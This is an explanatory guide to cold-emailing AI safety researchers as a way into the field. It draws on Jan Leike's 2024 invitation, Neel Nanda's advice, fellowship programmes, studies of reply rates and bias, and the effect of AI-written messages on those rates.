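# Cold outreach to AI safety researchers as a way into the field

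## What is cold outreach, and where does it fit among the ways into AI safety?

Cold outreach is an email or direct message (DM) to someone the sender has never been in contact with. A DM is a private message on a social platform such as X or LinkedIn, or in a conference app. In AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, the sender is usually a student, an engineer or a researcher from a neighbouring subject. The recipient already has a job in the field, at a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, a university or a non-profit. The sender may want advice, feedback, mentorship or a job.

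A warm introduction, by contrast, is a first contact made through someone both sides know, who vouches for the newcomer and stakes a little of their own reputation on it. Someone who writes cold has no such backing, so the message itself has to include any evidence of their ability or interest. The useful kind of evidence is a costly signal, which is hard to produce without the ability or interest it shows. For example, repeating a published experiment and finding out why the results differ takes days and a fair amount of skill, and most people who lack the interest will not bother, whereas anybody can write that they care deeply about AI risk.

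Some researchers publicly invite strangers to write to them, for example about joining a team. A message answering such an open invitation is still cold, since the two people have never been in touch, but the sender knows that the recipient wanted roughly this kind of mail.

### What the sender is asking for

"Reaching out" covers requests that take very different amounts of the other person's time. A narrow question about a paper, such as why its author chose one baseline over another, may take five minutes, and the author may be the only person who can answer it. Feedback on a project can easily take an hour, or more if the write-up is poor, because the reader has to understand the project before saying anything useful about it. These times are rough guesses, as nobody seems to have measured them.

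Mentorship is a much larger request. Meeting for one hour a week for twelve weeks takes twelve hours, not counting the time the mentor spends reading drafts. A collaboration can take even more time, but the recipient gets results and a co-author in return.

Referrals and jobs fit this scale badly. A referral takes only a few minutes to write, but the recipient has to vouch to an employer for someone they have never met. Recipients usually can't offer a job themselves. Even a team lead at a large company will normally have to send a promising stranger through the same interviews as everybody else, so a job-seeker can realistically expect a reply to offer only a look at their work and an opinion on whether to apply.

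### Jan Leike's invitation of May 2024

The technology press reported on one open invitation. Jan Leike had worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, first at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, where he and cofounder Ilya Sutskever ran the "superalignment" team. The team was meant to understand the risks of much more powerful future systems and make sure people could control them. In May 2024 Leike resigned, complaining that safety "has taken a backseat to shiny products". According to *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024), OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised and disbanded it less than a year after it began.

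Later that month, Leike announced on X that he was joining Anthropic, a rival company, to "continue the superalignment mission". He named three research areas for his new team and told people interested in joining that his DMs were open. Neowin's *Former OpenAI safety head, Jan Leike, joins rival firm Anthropic* paraphrases this as an offer to anyone with the necessary skills. Neowin also reports, citing TechCrunch's unnamed source, that Anthropic employees already working on scalable oversight would now report to Leike, so his new team had members from the start.

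Scalable oversight, the first area in the post, means finding ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to judge directly. One candidate method is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a human decides which model won.

In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for human supervisors of a future system that outclasses them, and the experimenter looks at how much of the strong model's ability survives the bad teaching. The usual score is the "performance gap recovered":

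PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's answers, and the ceiling is the performance the same model reaches after training on correct answers. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

Automated alignment research, the remaining area, means building AI systems that can do alignment research and making sure those systems are trustworthy. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from when he was at OpenAI, Leike agreed that this was much like recruiting people into the field, except that AI scales better because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs". This is an odd recruitment pitch, since Leike was asking strangers to join a team that hoped, among other things, to automate their work.

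That hope has since been partly met. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on weak-to-strong methods with small public models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents running on Claude, the company's own model, then reached 0.97 in five more days. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. This probably both helps and hurts people who write cold. An outsider can now run experiments that would once have needed a team. But if an agent can do the work for $22 an hour, a finished experiment is weaker evidence of the sender's ability than it was in 2024, and the hard part may become choosing a good question and being able to defend the answer.

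In May 2024, readers of Leike's post learned the name of the person who would read their message, three topics they could compare their own work with, and that the team was forming that month. Careers pages seldom include such details. The timing mattered because a lead presumably has more freedom over whom to bring in while a team is forming than a year later.

Leike did not say what people should send, such as a CV, a link to some code, or two paragraphs on weak-to-strong generalization. The phrase "necessary skills" is Neowin's, and its article does not list those skills either. Leike did not promise to answer, and it was unclear whether a DM would replace a formal application, help one along, or only get the sender a link to the application form. He also set no closing date, so someone who finds the post today cannot tell whether the offer still stands.

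The episode is good evidence that a senior researcher wanted messages from strangers. Nobody seems to have published how many people wrote, how many heard back, or whether Leike hired any of them.

### Other invitations

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks, reported in September 2025 that his new colleague Josh Engels welcomed cold emails. Nanda's report mentions only this general welcome, whereas Leike had asked for people who wanted to join one team with three named topics. The invitation also reached the public through Nanda, who has a much larger audience than Engels. Both Leike and Engels had just started new jobs. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but people who have just changed jobs might be more open to strangers because they have had less time to fill their calendars with students and projects.

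Nanda offers a more structured way of doing this. He has written a public document for people who want to work with him through MATS, a mentoring programme in which newcomers do several months of AI safety research under an established researcher. Unlike Leike's readers, these applicants have guidance to prepare from, but they have to apply through the programme and on its timetable.

EA Global (EAG) is a series of conferences for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many of whom regard AI as one of the most pressing problems. The organisers encourage attendees to message strangers and ask for meetings. Messaging a stranger through the conference app is still cold outreach, but the recipient has chosen to attend an event where such requests are ordinary, though they remain free to decline.

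### The formal routes

In 2026, people who want to work with Leike have more official options than a DM. MATS has a mentor page for him that describes him as co-leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and he uses the same words on his own website. His exact title today is a little uncertain, because Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, calls Evan Hubinger the company's alignment science lead. The two men may share the job, or their responsibilities may have shifted.

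The most direct route is a job application. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which was on the company's site in January 2026, lists seven research topics, including scalable oversight and automated alignment research. Weak-to-strong generalization is no longer listed separately. Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience, some involvement in empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety work. It says candidates need no formal education credentials, but further down it requires a bachelor's degree "or equivalent experience". Candidates apply through an online form, and the posting doesn't mention writing to the team. By the end of June, "Alignment Science" in the job title had been shortened to "Alignment" and the salary was $350,000, according to the copy in Fast AI Jobs' *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026).

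Anthropic also warns applicants in the January posting that its recruiters write only from the company's own email domain. So someone who sends a researcher a DM on X and gets an enthusiastic reply about a job should be suspicious if the conversation does not move to a company email address fairly soon.

People without that much experience can apply to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a paid four-month placement. Unlike in cold outreach, Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose among them. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic listed Leike as a potential mentor and offered a stipend of $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows mostly use public models and tools, so an outsider can try the same kind of work before applying. Anthropic tells candidates that they don't need a doctorate, published papers or earlier experience in machine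 learning, and reports that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time. That figure covers only people who got into the program, about 1.6% of applicants by one second-hand estimate.

Several other programmes are similar. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people outside the usual hiring channels, describes MATS as the largest and best known of them. Its fellows work full-time with a mentor in Berkeley or London for twelve weeks, and can extend for another six to twelve months. They get $1,250 a week to live on and $2,000 a week for computing. LASR Labs in London puts small teams on one project for thirteen weeks, from first idea to publication. ARENA, also in London, offers four to five weeks of training to engineers who are not yet ready for a research programme, and its whole curriculum is free online.

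Doctoral study is the slowest route, and Leike once recommended it. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, quote him advising a doctorate in machine learning for anyone in a position to do one, because the field most lacked people with that training or equivalent experience. The suggested path was to earn a degree in computer science and mathematics, publish at least one paper before applying, and then look for a supervisor with plenty of time to give. The fellowships have since opened a shorter way in for people who can already run experiments. A doctorate still offers several years with a supervisor whose job includes answering the student's questions, which a twelve-week programme cannot.

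Cold outreach has the practical advantage of having no deadline, while most programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows. MATS, for instance, closed applications on September 6, 2026 for a cohort that starts on January 19, 2027. For the months in between, cleverhack recommends filling in the expression-of-interest forms that nearly every programme keeps. A form puts the newcomer on a list for the next round, but if they want an opinion on a half-finished project before then, they have to write to a person.

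## Whom should a newcomer write to, and what should the message say?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has probably published more advice on these two questions than anyone else in AI safety, most of it in 2025. His team works on mechanistic interpretability. Engineers train a neural network rather than program it, so they can read every number in it and still not know why it gives a particular answer. In *About Me*, Nanda describes the team's job as taking a trained network and trying to reverse engineer the algorithms and structures it has learned.

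He has read a lot of messages from strangers. When 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, interviewed him in September 2025, he was 26, had no doctorate and had mentored about 50 people. His advice describes what makes one busy recipient answer, and he has not published a count of which messages worked.

### Choosing the recipient

Nanda encourages anyone thinking of emailing him to email somebody else. Newcomers tend to write to the most visible person in an area, such as the lead of the team they want to join or a prominent professor. He told 80,000 Hours that this is a mistake because those people get the most mail and have the least time. He answers even excellent requests for mentorship only by telling the sender to apply to him through MATS, a programme his website already mentions.

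Nanda suggests writing to people who joined a team in the last six months or so, or who wrote a good paper during MATS. He would generally pick a paper's first author over its last, because he thinks first authors are more likely to have time. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the experiments, and the last author is usually the senior researcher who supervised them. First authors may also know more about a technical question, because they remember failed settings that the supervisor may never have heard about.

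Nanda has a stake in this advice, since following it would mean fewer emails for him to read, but people without that stake agree with him. *The leaky AI safety pipeline* (2026), by an independent researcher, disputes much of Nanda's other advice but also tells newcomers to email people whose papers they like and to prefer the less famous ones. The researcher got a first AI security paper into a workshop without contacting anyone whose work it built on, and regrets not writing to them. In biology, *Unlocking the power of virtual networking for early-career researchers*, an article in *eLife*, likewise warns against fixating on "the expert", who is almost always extremely busy. None of these sources gives reply rates for junior and senior recipients, so the case for writing to less famous researchers rests on experience and common sense.

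It makes sense to write to a team lead instead if the lead has publicly asked for messages, as Jan Leike did, or if the newcomer has a question that only the lead can answer, such as whether the team expects to hire next year.

A newcomer can also write to several people. For conferences, Nanda suggests starting early and approaching both busier and less busy people, with much less effort for the less busy ones. Anyone who sends several people the same request should tell them so. A coach commenting on *Guidelines for cold messaging people* received a message that had apparently gone to other coaches too, and thought it was rude that the sender didn't mention this. If the coaches had known, they could have agreed on who would reply.

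### What to ask for first

Nanda advises against asking a stranger for mentorship in a first message, because it is a big commitment. He suggests asking for a chat about the recipient's paper or the sender's own work building on it, or for feedback on a few project ideas. If the chat goes well, it may lead to mentoring. The recipient can agree to half an hour without committing to three months of mentoring, and will get a much better idea of how the newcomer thinks. The newcomer also learns whether the recipient gives good advice, which matters because, Nanda warns, many mentors are not great researchers.

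An even smaller request may do better. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that there is a decent chance he will answer an email if he can do it within a minute, but that he sets a high bar for anything longer. Schaeffer allows more time in *Advice on Sending Cold Emails* (2023). His emails have three sentences, which introduce the sender, explain the choice of recipient, and make a concrete request that the recipient can fulfill in 15 minutes or less.

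Schaeffer also explains why a narrow question works better than a broad one. If he asks an expert to explain eigenvalues, a standard topic in linear algebra, the expert will tell him to read Wikipedia. If he asks about a small but important detail in a niche that only the expert understands, the expert feels more obliged to help because nobody else can. Schaeffer says the format works for him and for the people he has shared it with, but this evidence is anecdotal, and he is writing about cold emails in general, not AI safety specifically. His point about eigenvalues has become stronger since 2023, because a chatbot can now explain them in as much detail as anyone wants.

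A job referral is a poor first request. *Strangers calling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people not to write if all they want is a referral.

### The parts of the message

In *Advice for Sending Cold Messages to Busy People at EAG*, Nanda and Jemima (2025) write that a busy recipient is trying to estimate how much good it would do to help the sender. That depends on how much the sender is likely to achieve and how much a conversation would change that. Half an hour with a fairly good researcher who has to choose between two job offers by Friday may do more good than half an hour with a brilliant one who needs nothing. The sender doesn't have to offer anything in return, since Nanda is happy to have conversations that bring him no direct benefit.

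They recommend opening with one or two sentences on the sender's job or studies and any research experience. The closer the sender's work is to the recipient's, the more detail helps. For example, naming a former collaborator in interpretability is useful when writing to Nanda but not to a molecular biologist.

After that come one to three pieces of evidence that the sender is likely to do something valuable, at a sentence or two each.

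The sender then explains what they want help with, in anything from a sentence to a paragraph. Nanda is most enthusiastic when his advice might affect a particular decision. Jemima gives an example from her first EAG, when she was an undergraduate at Durham University planning a year in China. She wrote to an expert on covid and China, and because of the advice she applied to go to Taiwan instead of China, which stayed closed. Nanda will also talk to promising people who have no such decision to make yet, because he thinks they will face plenty later.

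The sender can explain in one or two sentences why the recipient is the right person to help, but can skip this if it is obvious. If the recipient has written about the subject, the sender should mention having read it and say why they still want to talk, because otherwise the recipient may spend the meeting recommending their own blog post.

It also helps to check how old that reading is. Nanda's website still describes his team's work as reverse engineering. According to his MATS mentor page, *Neel Nanda*, he has been more pessimistic about the ambitious kind of interpretability since mid-2024 and now prefers practical uses such as monitoring deployed systems for harmful behaviour. Someone who read only the website could easily pitch him the kind of project he has lost faith in.

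The message ends with at least one concrete question. A good question shows that the sender has thought about the problem and lets the recipient judge whether they are the right person to answer.

Nanda's advice on email doesn't quite fit this order. He tells senders to assume that the reader could stop at any sentence, so they should put the most impressive facts in the first sentence or two and bold the key phrases. He also wants a quick question up front, but the facts and the question can't both come first. His comments to 80,000 Hours suggest a way to choose. If the recipient could answer within a minute, the question should be the most prominent thing in the email. If answering would take longer, the sender should lead with whatever would make a busy person want to spend the time. The order probably matters less in a conference app, where people expect short messages from strangers.

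Longer material belongs in a separate document. Some people have sent Nanda a one-paragraph summary with a link. He likes this because he can see at once that he doesn't have a 3,000-word email to read, and he can click through if he is interested.

### What counts as evidence

Nanda wants newcomers to list their achievements, even though many people feel awkward doing so to a stranger. He has to choose between messages and can't consider facts he doesn't have. He suggests saying that the recipient must get many such emails and that the next few lines are meant to help them prioritise. In the conference post he admits that this advice may set off some readers' impostor syndrome, and tells them to write anyway.

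Besides finished research, he accepts evidence such as a prize the recipient may have heard of, a job somewhere prestigious, or a recommendation from someone the recipient trusts. For people early in their careers, a record of steady self-teaching is useful evidence of conscientiousness. He told 80,000 Hours that a contribution to a serious open-source library, or a description of what the sender did on a particular paper, often interests him more than the name of a lab.

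A good question can be evidence too. Nanda is willing, if he has time, to teach someone who asks a sensible question he doesn't usually hear or proposes a good extension of a paper. This is encouraging for people with nothing on their CV, although asking a good question about a paper normally requires understanding it.

Work that builds on the recipient's own research is especially helpful to include. Nanda considers it very flattering and a signal that takes a fair amount of effort to send. Intelligent remarks about a paper are a weaker signal now that a language model can write them.

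Nanda and Jemima include two sample messages from quite different senders. One is a final-year undergraduate with a summer internship at Microsoft. In their spare time they have replicated a paper which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. They have tried the same method on other concepts and published both the failures and the successes. They are planning a project based on one of Nanda's papers, and ask whether a linear probe or a sparse autoencoder would suit it better. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

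The other sender is a software engineer with little machine learning experience and no replication to show. They describe a system they built at a startup in about two weeks, using a small open language model, that processed incoming requests 30% faster while preserving privacy. They dropped out of university, keep failing CV screens, and ask how to get past them and whether to network more. This message is looser and never explains why Nanda should be the one to answer, but it shows that he doesn't expect everyone to have done research already. The samples are illustrations written for the post, so they show what Nanda and Jemima would like to receive, not which messages got a reply.

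### How specific the message has to be

Eugene Vinitsky, a machine learning researcher who works mainly outside AI safety, has a half-joking formula for this:

level of specificity = 1 / how established the sender is

A newcomer's message has to be more specific than an established researcher's, though nobody could put a number on how much this matters. A well-known professor can write "I'd like to talk about your paper" and get a meeting because of their name, but an undergraduate has to give the reader a reason to answer by saying which result they mean and what they have tried. Vinitsky thinks a generic email has almost no chance. He thinks the best emails describe work the sender wants to do, and that people should send them only if they really plan to do it. He estimates that about a quarter of his own emails now get a reply, compared with about a tenth earlier in his career.

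If the sender has misunderstood the paper, a specific message will make that obvious. But Vinitsky says that people can't change what they understand overnight, and that a recipient who is unkind about a misunderstanding is probably someone to avoid.

Nanda asks for a careful message when writing to busy people and is more relaxed about messages to others. An undergraduate needs to be most specific when writing to a famous team lead, and can be more casual with a doctoral student who has just published a first paper.

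### Offering to do the recipient's chores

A newcomer could also offer help instead of asking for it. Woods and peterbarnett (2023), in *What is it like doing AI safety work?*, asked ten researchers about the best and worst parts of their jobs. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, enjoyed coming up with ideas but not deciding which to pursue first. Alex Turner disliked unimportant emails and meetings. Scott Emmons complained about the fiddly work at the end of a project, such as getting the font sizes in the figures right. A commenter suggested that newcomers look through these complaints for a task they could do well and offer to take it over. Someone with product management experience might rank Saunders's ideas, and someone else might handle Turner's email.

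The reader expected some researchers to say no, and most of them probably would. Choosing between research ideas takes judgement that newcomers usually don't yet have, and few people would give a stranger access to their inbox. Fixing fonts is more realistic, but a researcher can now have an AI system do that. The list is also old, because the interviews took place about a year before the post came out.

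The idea works better for tasks that need nobody's permission. A newcomer can find a bug in the code released with a paper, fix it and send the author the fix. *The leaky AI safety pipeline*, by an independent researcher, similarly recommends proposing a simple extension of the recipient's paper, or a study that checks its results or compares them with another method. The author gets something useful, and can judge the newcomer by it.

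### A vague request, rewritten

Suppose a physics student called Ines Duarte sends this to a well-known team lead:

> Hi! I'm passionate about AI safety and I find your work really inspiring. I'm hoping to move into interpretability. Would you be willing to mentor me, or do you have 15 minutes to give me some career advice?

Ines, the paper, and the results below are invented, but messages like hers are common. *Tips for asking people for things* describes a real one in which the sender gave only their profession and asked for 15 minutes of career advice. The recipient couldn't tell what kind of advice the sender wanted, how it would help, or why they were the right person to give it.

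Ines has left out the most interesting thing about herself, which is that she has spent three weeks replicating a paper about a probe that detects when a chat model is lying. So she starts by changing the recipient to Daniel, the paper's first author, who will understand her results without explanation and probably gets less mail than the team lead.

Next she replaces "passionate about AI safety" with what she found. Her probe was right 91% of the time on the paper's test set, close to the published 94%, but only 62% of the time after she translated the statements into Portuguese. Guessing would score 50%. Daniel now knows that she can run the experiment and that she looked for cases where the probe fails. An AI agent could have done much of the replication, so she links to a write-up that shows how well she understands it.

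She cuts "really inspiring", which she could write to anybody, and mentions the appendix in which Daniel compared different layers of the network, so he can see why she is asking him in particular.

Finally, Ines replaces her request for mentorship with a specific question. She has six weeks free and two ideas for how to spend them, so she asks Daniel which he would try first. He can see how his answer would affect her plans, and he can reply in one line. She still mentions a call, but he can ignore that and still help her.

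> Hi Daniel,
>
> I'm a physics master's student in Porto. **I replicated your lie-detection probe** on a smaller open model: 91% accuracy on your test set, against your 94%. When I translated the statements into Portuguese, it fell to 62%. Code and a two-page write-up, including what failed, are here: (link).
>
> I have six weeks to find out why. I could retrain the probe on both languages, or first check whether another layer works better for Portuguese. You compared layers in your appendix, so you may have a hunch.
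>
> **Which would you try first?** One line would help a lot. If the write-up interests you, I'd also love a 15-minute call.
>
> Thanks,
> Ines Duarte

Daniel could answer the question in a minute, but it comes near the end because he needs to read about the Portuguese result to understand it. The bold type helps him find it. For a DM, Ines could cut the message to Schaeffer's three sentences: one on who she is and what she replicated, one on the drop in Portuguese, and the question.

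## How do researchers decide which messages to answer?

Researchers who get more mail than they can answer decide quickly which messages to reply to. Neel Nanda either replies as soon as he has read an email or never looks at it again, so a good message that reaches him on a bad day may get no answer.

This habit favours questions he can answer within a minute. For anything longer, he goes by the achievements senders list, which he told 80,000 Hours is an "incredibly noisy" way to judge people. He presumably misses some who would have been worth helping. He sends all requests for mentorship to MATS.

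### What researchers ask for on their websites

Some researchers do part of the sorting in advance. Nanda publishes his email address for people who have thoughts on his writing, and apologises on the same page for not having time to answer everyone. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher at Google DeepMind, asks people to read his careers FAQ before writing to him about careers. Karolina Korgul, who writes about AI safety and mentors newcomers, has a form for requesting a 25-minute video chat or regular mentoring, and promises only a best effort to respond. Korgul took some of these practices from Rosalind Picard, an MIT professor who gets over 1,000 emails a day, which would take more than five hours to read at 20 seconds each.

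These are only three researchers' policies, and others may want something different, so it helps to check a person's website before writing to them.

An email address on a personal homepage is a mild invitation to write, in a way that a forum username is not. In a discussion of *Guidelines for cold messaging people*, Severin Seehrich explains having put an address on a homepage because messages from strangers are welcome. Seehrich had not considered that readers might take the guidelines as encouragement to message people at random on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post, and thanked a commenter for explaining the unwritten norms there.

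The etiquette seems fairly relaxed. Strangers may write if they make clear what they want, and recipients may decline or not answer. A sender can't learn much from silence, because the recipient may not have read past the first line. Eugene Vinitsky, a machine learning researcher, says people forget the emails they ignore. He thinks they will hold a message against the sender only if it was obnoxious or if the sender gets angry about not hearing back.

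### How often strangers get a reply

Nobody seems to have published how often AI safety researchers answer newcomers. One of the nearest figures comes from Vael Gates, who as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford emailed authors from two large machine learning conferences to ask for research interviews. Usually fewer than 5% replied. Gates was writing to machine learning researchers in general, did not mention AI safety, and wanted an interview rather than advice. Those who replied tended to be sociable and have time to spare, and some wanted the payment.

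A second reply is much easier to get than a first. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, 82 of 86 researchers who had already given an interview answered a follow-up email or a reminder.

Vinitsky estimates that about 10% of his cold emails got replies early in his career and that about 25% do now. His situation is closer to a newcomer's, but he is relying on memory. Two experiments outside AI safety give more reliable numbers.

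For *Informed Choices* (2026), Gallen and Wasserman recruited real undergraduates in 2020 to message professionals in finance, consulting, law and data science on a networking site. The 76 students in the final sample contacted 7,367 people, and 12% replied. The experimenters randomly assigned the question each professional received. A broad question about the pros and cons of a career got replies from 10% of recipients, while a specific one, such as whether work/life balance was a concern in the field, got replies from 14% or 15%.

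This usefully supports the advice to ask something specific, which is based mostly on anecdotes. But the specific questions were also easier to answer, since a "yes" or "no" was enough. None of them was about the recipient's own work, so the result doesn't show whether it helps a newcomer to read a researcher's paper before writing to them.

Milkman, Akinola and Chugh found a far higher reply rate in *What Happens Before?* (2015). In 2010, they emailed 6,548 professors at 259 American universities in the names of fictional students who were considering a doctorate. Each student said they would be on campus that day or the following Monday and asked for ten minutes to discuss the professor's research. Sixty-seven percent of the professors replied, and nearly all of those were willing to help in some way.

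The email was quite generic, mentioning the student's "considerable interest" in the professor's research but no specific paper or result. Finding doctoral students is part of a professor's job, though, and in 2010 professors could assume that a person had written the email. A safety researcher at a company has less reason to answer a student, so a 67% reply rate is probably much too optimistic for AI safety.

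In the experiment by Milkman and colleagues, 95% of replies arrived within 48 hours. About 64 of every 100 professors replied in those two days and 3 more by the end of the week, so a student who had heard nothing after two days could expect an answer that week from fewer than one in ten of the remaining professors. This fits Nanda's habit of answering at once or never. On the networking site, most replies came within two weeks. A short reminder might help if the first message arrived at a bad moment, but neither experiment compared people who got a reminder with people who didn't.

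Low reply rates matter less to someone who writes to several people. If each message has probability p of getting a reply, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one reply to n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Reply rate | 5 messages | 10 messages | 20 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 25% | 76% | 94% | over 99% |

Replies aren't independent, however, because the same person writes all the messages. Suppose newcomers get a 10% reply rate on average, but half of them write emails with an 18% chance of a reply and the other half write emails with a 2% chance. With ten messages, the better writers have an 86% chance of hearing from somebody and the worse ones have an 18% chance. The average is 52%, compared with 65% if every email had a 10% chance independently. The recipients also have things in common. For example, ten interpretability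 researchers may all be rushing to meet the same conference deadline.

Newcomers usually don't know which half they are in, so it is better to send three or four messages and rewrite the draft if nobody answers than to send the same flawed draft to 20 people.

### Unequal treatment

Milkman and her colleagues tested whether professors treat students differently by race and gender. The emails they sent were identical except for the proposed meeting day and the student's name, which was one of 20, such as Brad Anderson, Keisha Thomas or Raj Singh. In a separate survey, people almost always guessed the intended race and gender from these names.

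| Meeting requested for | What the professor did | White men | Women and minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | Replied | 69% | 67% |
| Same day | Agreed to meet | 36% | 37% |
| Next Monday | Replied | 74% | 64% |
| Next Monday | Agreed to meet | 48% | 38% |

The small differences for same-day meetings could easily be chance, but the ten-point gaps for the following Monday are too large for that. The experimenters think people who get a request for today mostly check whether they are free. With a request for next week, they consider whether the meeting is worthwhile, and stereotypes can affect that judgement.

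Milkman and colleagues estimated that men with Indian names were 17 percentage points less likely than white men to get a reply when asking for a meeting the following week, after adjusting for factors such as the professor's rank. The gap was 12 points for Chinese men, 9 for Hispanic men, 8 for Black men and 5 for white women. In engineering and computer science, the category closest to AI safety, the estimated gap for women and minorities as a whole was about 11 points.

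The study found bias only in who got a reply. Once professors had answered, they were no less likely to agree to meet women and minority students. This makes the bias hard to notice, because a student who gets no reply can't tell whether the professor was busy, and a professor who skips an email may never think about why.

Katherine Milkman used to delete emails from strangers. She told Knowledge at Wharton that she now tries to respond to all of them in the same way, and that organisations should have a policy for such requests instead of relying on gut instinct. Nanda's standard answer about mentorship is such a policy because everyone gets the same one, although he still has to choose among the applicants later.

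Milkman advises students to attach a CV and name people they have worked with, so that doubts about their quality can't count against them. She also suggests writing to people of their own race, but the evidence for this is weaker, because only Chinese students clearly benefited in the 2015 analysis.

Gallen and Wasserman found no gender gap in reply rates to their broad question. But the professionals who replied were twice as likely to bring up work/life balance with women, usually in a discouraging way.

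Nobody seems to have run either experiment on AI safety researchers. Vinitsky acknowledges that people with names like his get better responses, which is another reason for newcomers not to expect his 25%.

### What AI-written messages have changed

In *Why I am not reading your AI-generated email* (2026), Ran Blekhman writes that he asks prospective members of his biology lab to send him an informal email about themselves, and that he has recruited nearly all his postdocs this way. The number of emails has grown a lot in the past year. He now regularly gets 20 a day, almost all of them AI-generated, and can't bring himself to read them.

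Blekhman generally likes AI, so this reaction surprised him. He used to take the effort of writing as a sign that the sender had thought about why they wanted to join his lab. Now the emails all sound alike, and he can't tell whether someone who praises his latest paper has read it. He wonders whether some candidates even know they have written to him, since an AI agent could have made a list of labs and emailed them all. He now warns on his recruiting page that clearly AI-generated emails are unlikely to get a reply, though he doesn't mind people using AI to polish something they wrote themselves.

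Blekhman's is one account from biology, but he says many colleagues report the same. Writers get such emails too. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes people asking an AI system to find 500 recipients and write each a customised message, often mentioning obscure parts of their work. This is awkward for newcomers because most guides to cold email recommend mentioning the recipient's work.

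To ignore AI-written messages, a recipient has to recognise them. A polite, carefully structured email from someone writing in their second language could easily look generated. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), the study Blekhman cites on how AI has affected cover letters, says that detection tools are error-prone.

On Freelancer.com, people bid for short remote jobs with a price and a cover letter. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a letter tailored to the job. Cui and colleagues analysed 5 million letters for over 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by how many keywords a letter shared with the job post, and compared workers who had the button with workers who didn't, before and after the launch.

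Workers who used the button sent letters that were much more tailored. Their chance of a callback (on this site, a private conversation with the employer) rose by about 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. That estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the benefit faded after two months.

Employers also began to treat the letters differently after the launch. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79%. Employers gave slightly more weight to review scores, which newcomers don't have because the scores summarise workers' past jobs on the site.

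An example with invented numbers shows why a tailored message loses its value. Suppose 20 of every 100 people who email a researcher are seriously interested, and 16 of them write a tailored email. Only 8 of the other 80 do the same. The researcher gets 24 tailored emails, two thirds of them from serious people. If AI lets 40 of those 80 send a tailored email, the researcher gets 56, and only 29% are from serious people. The serious senders' emails are no different, but the researcher now has much less reason to read them.

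The 51% figure describes freelance jobs, not cold emails, and the new button may not explain all of it, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier. About half of the correlation also remained. But Prasanna Parasurama, a researcher quoted in MIT IDE's *Can costly signals fix hiring*, says generative AI has "completely eroded" the signal in cover letters.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that recruiters who learn that applicants are using language models place more value on high-quality letters written by a person. On Freelancer.com, workers who spent longer editing the AI's draft were more likely to get the job, although most sent it with little or no change. The editing may not have caused this, because people probably take more care over jobs that suit them.

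### Whether research is still a costly signal

In September 2025, Nanda still trusted research that builds on the recipient's paper as a sign of real effort. AI agents have since become much better at research, so this sign may now be less reliable.

Anthropic's agents cost $22 an hour, so a ten-hour replication costs $220. Sending 500 researchers replications of their own papers would cost $110,000, which hardly anybody will spend. A link to such a replication is therefore still decent evidence that the sender is interested in this particular recipient.

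A $220 replication is much weaker evidence of ability than of interest, since someone who has never trained a model can pay the same amount as an expert. It is also weaker evidence of interest if the price is low. At $2 per replication, sending one with each of 500 messages would cost $1,000, and some people would probably pay that.

Checking the work also takes the recipient's time. A researcher who gets a surprising result from a stranger has to work out whether it is a discovery or a bug, and can no longer assume that the sender has checked. A newcomer can make this easier by saying which parts an AI agent did and which results they checked by hand. This is honest, and it shows some judgement that the replication alone doesn't.

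The recipient can also test the sender's understanding with a follow-up question. In the invented example of Ines and her lie-detection probe, Daniel might ask what she expected to happen when she translated the statements, and what would change her mind about the cause. If he asked by email, she could have an AI system draft her answer, so a short call would be a better test. But a call takes 15 minutes rather than one, and a busy researcher can't offer it to everybody who sends a good link.

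## Does a reply lead to a job?

A reply usually doesn't lead directly to a job. It tends to bring a bit of advice or a short call, and a lot has to go right before the newcomer gets an offer. They might try what the researcher suggested, send back the results, and end up working with the researcher on a small project. After a few months, the researcher would know how the newcomer works and could recommend them to a team that is hiring, but the newcomer would still have to pass the interviews.

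Trenton Bricken, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described a path much like this on the Dwarkesh Podcast. As a graduate student he worked on sparse neural networks, in which only a few neurons are active at a time. He happened to mention this to a group of people at a conference, including Tristan Hume of Anthropic, which was working on something closely related. Bricken later showed Hume drafts of his paper, became Hume's resident (a temporary research post), and then got a full-time job. They met in person, so this wasn't strictly cold outreach, but an email could have started the same conversation.

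### Why employers want to hear from someone they trust

Neel Nanda describes hiring as a bet, because managers have little information and every applicant is trying to look like the perfect fit. Published research helps because it is hard to fake. If it is good enough, Nanda says, interviewers may only check for red flags and confirm that the applicant can write code and run experiments.

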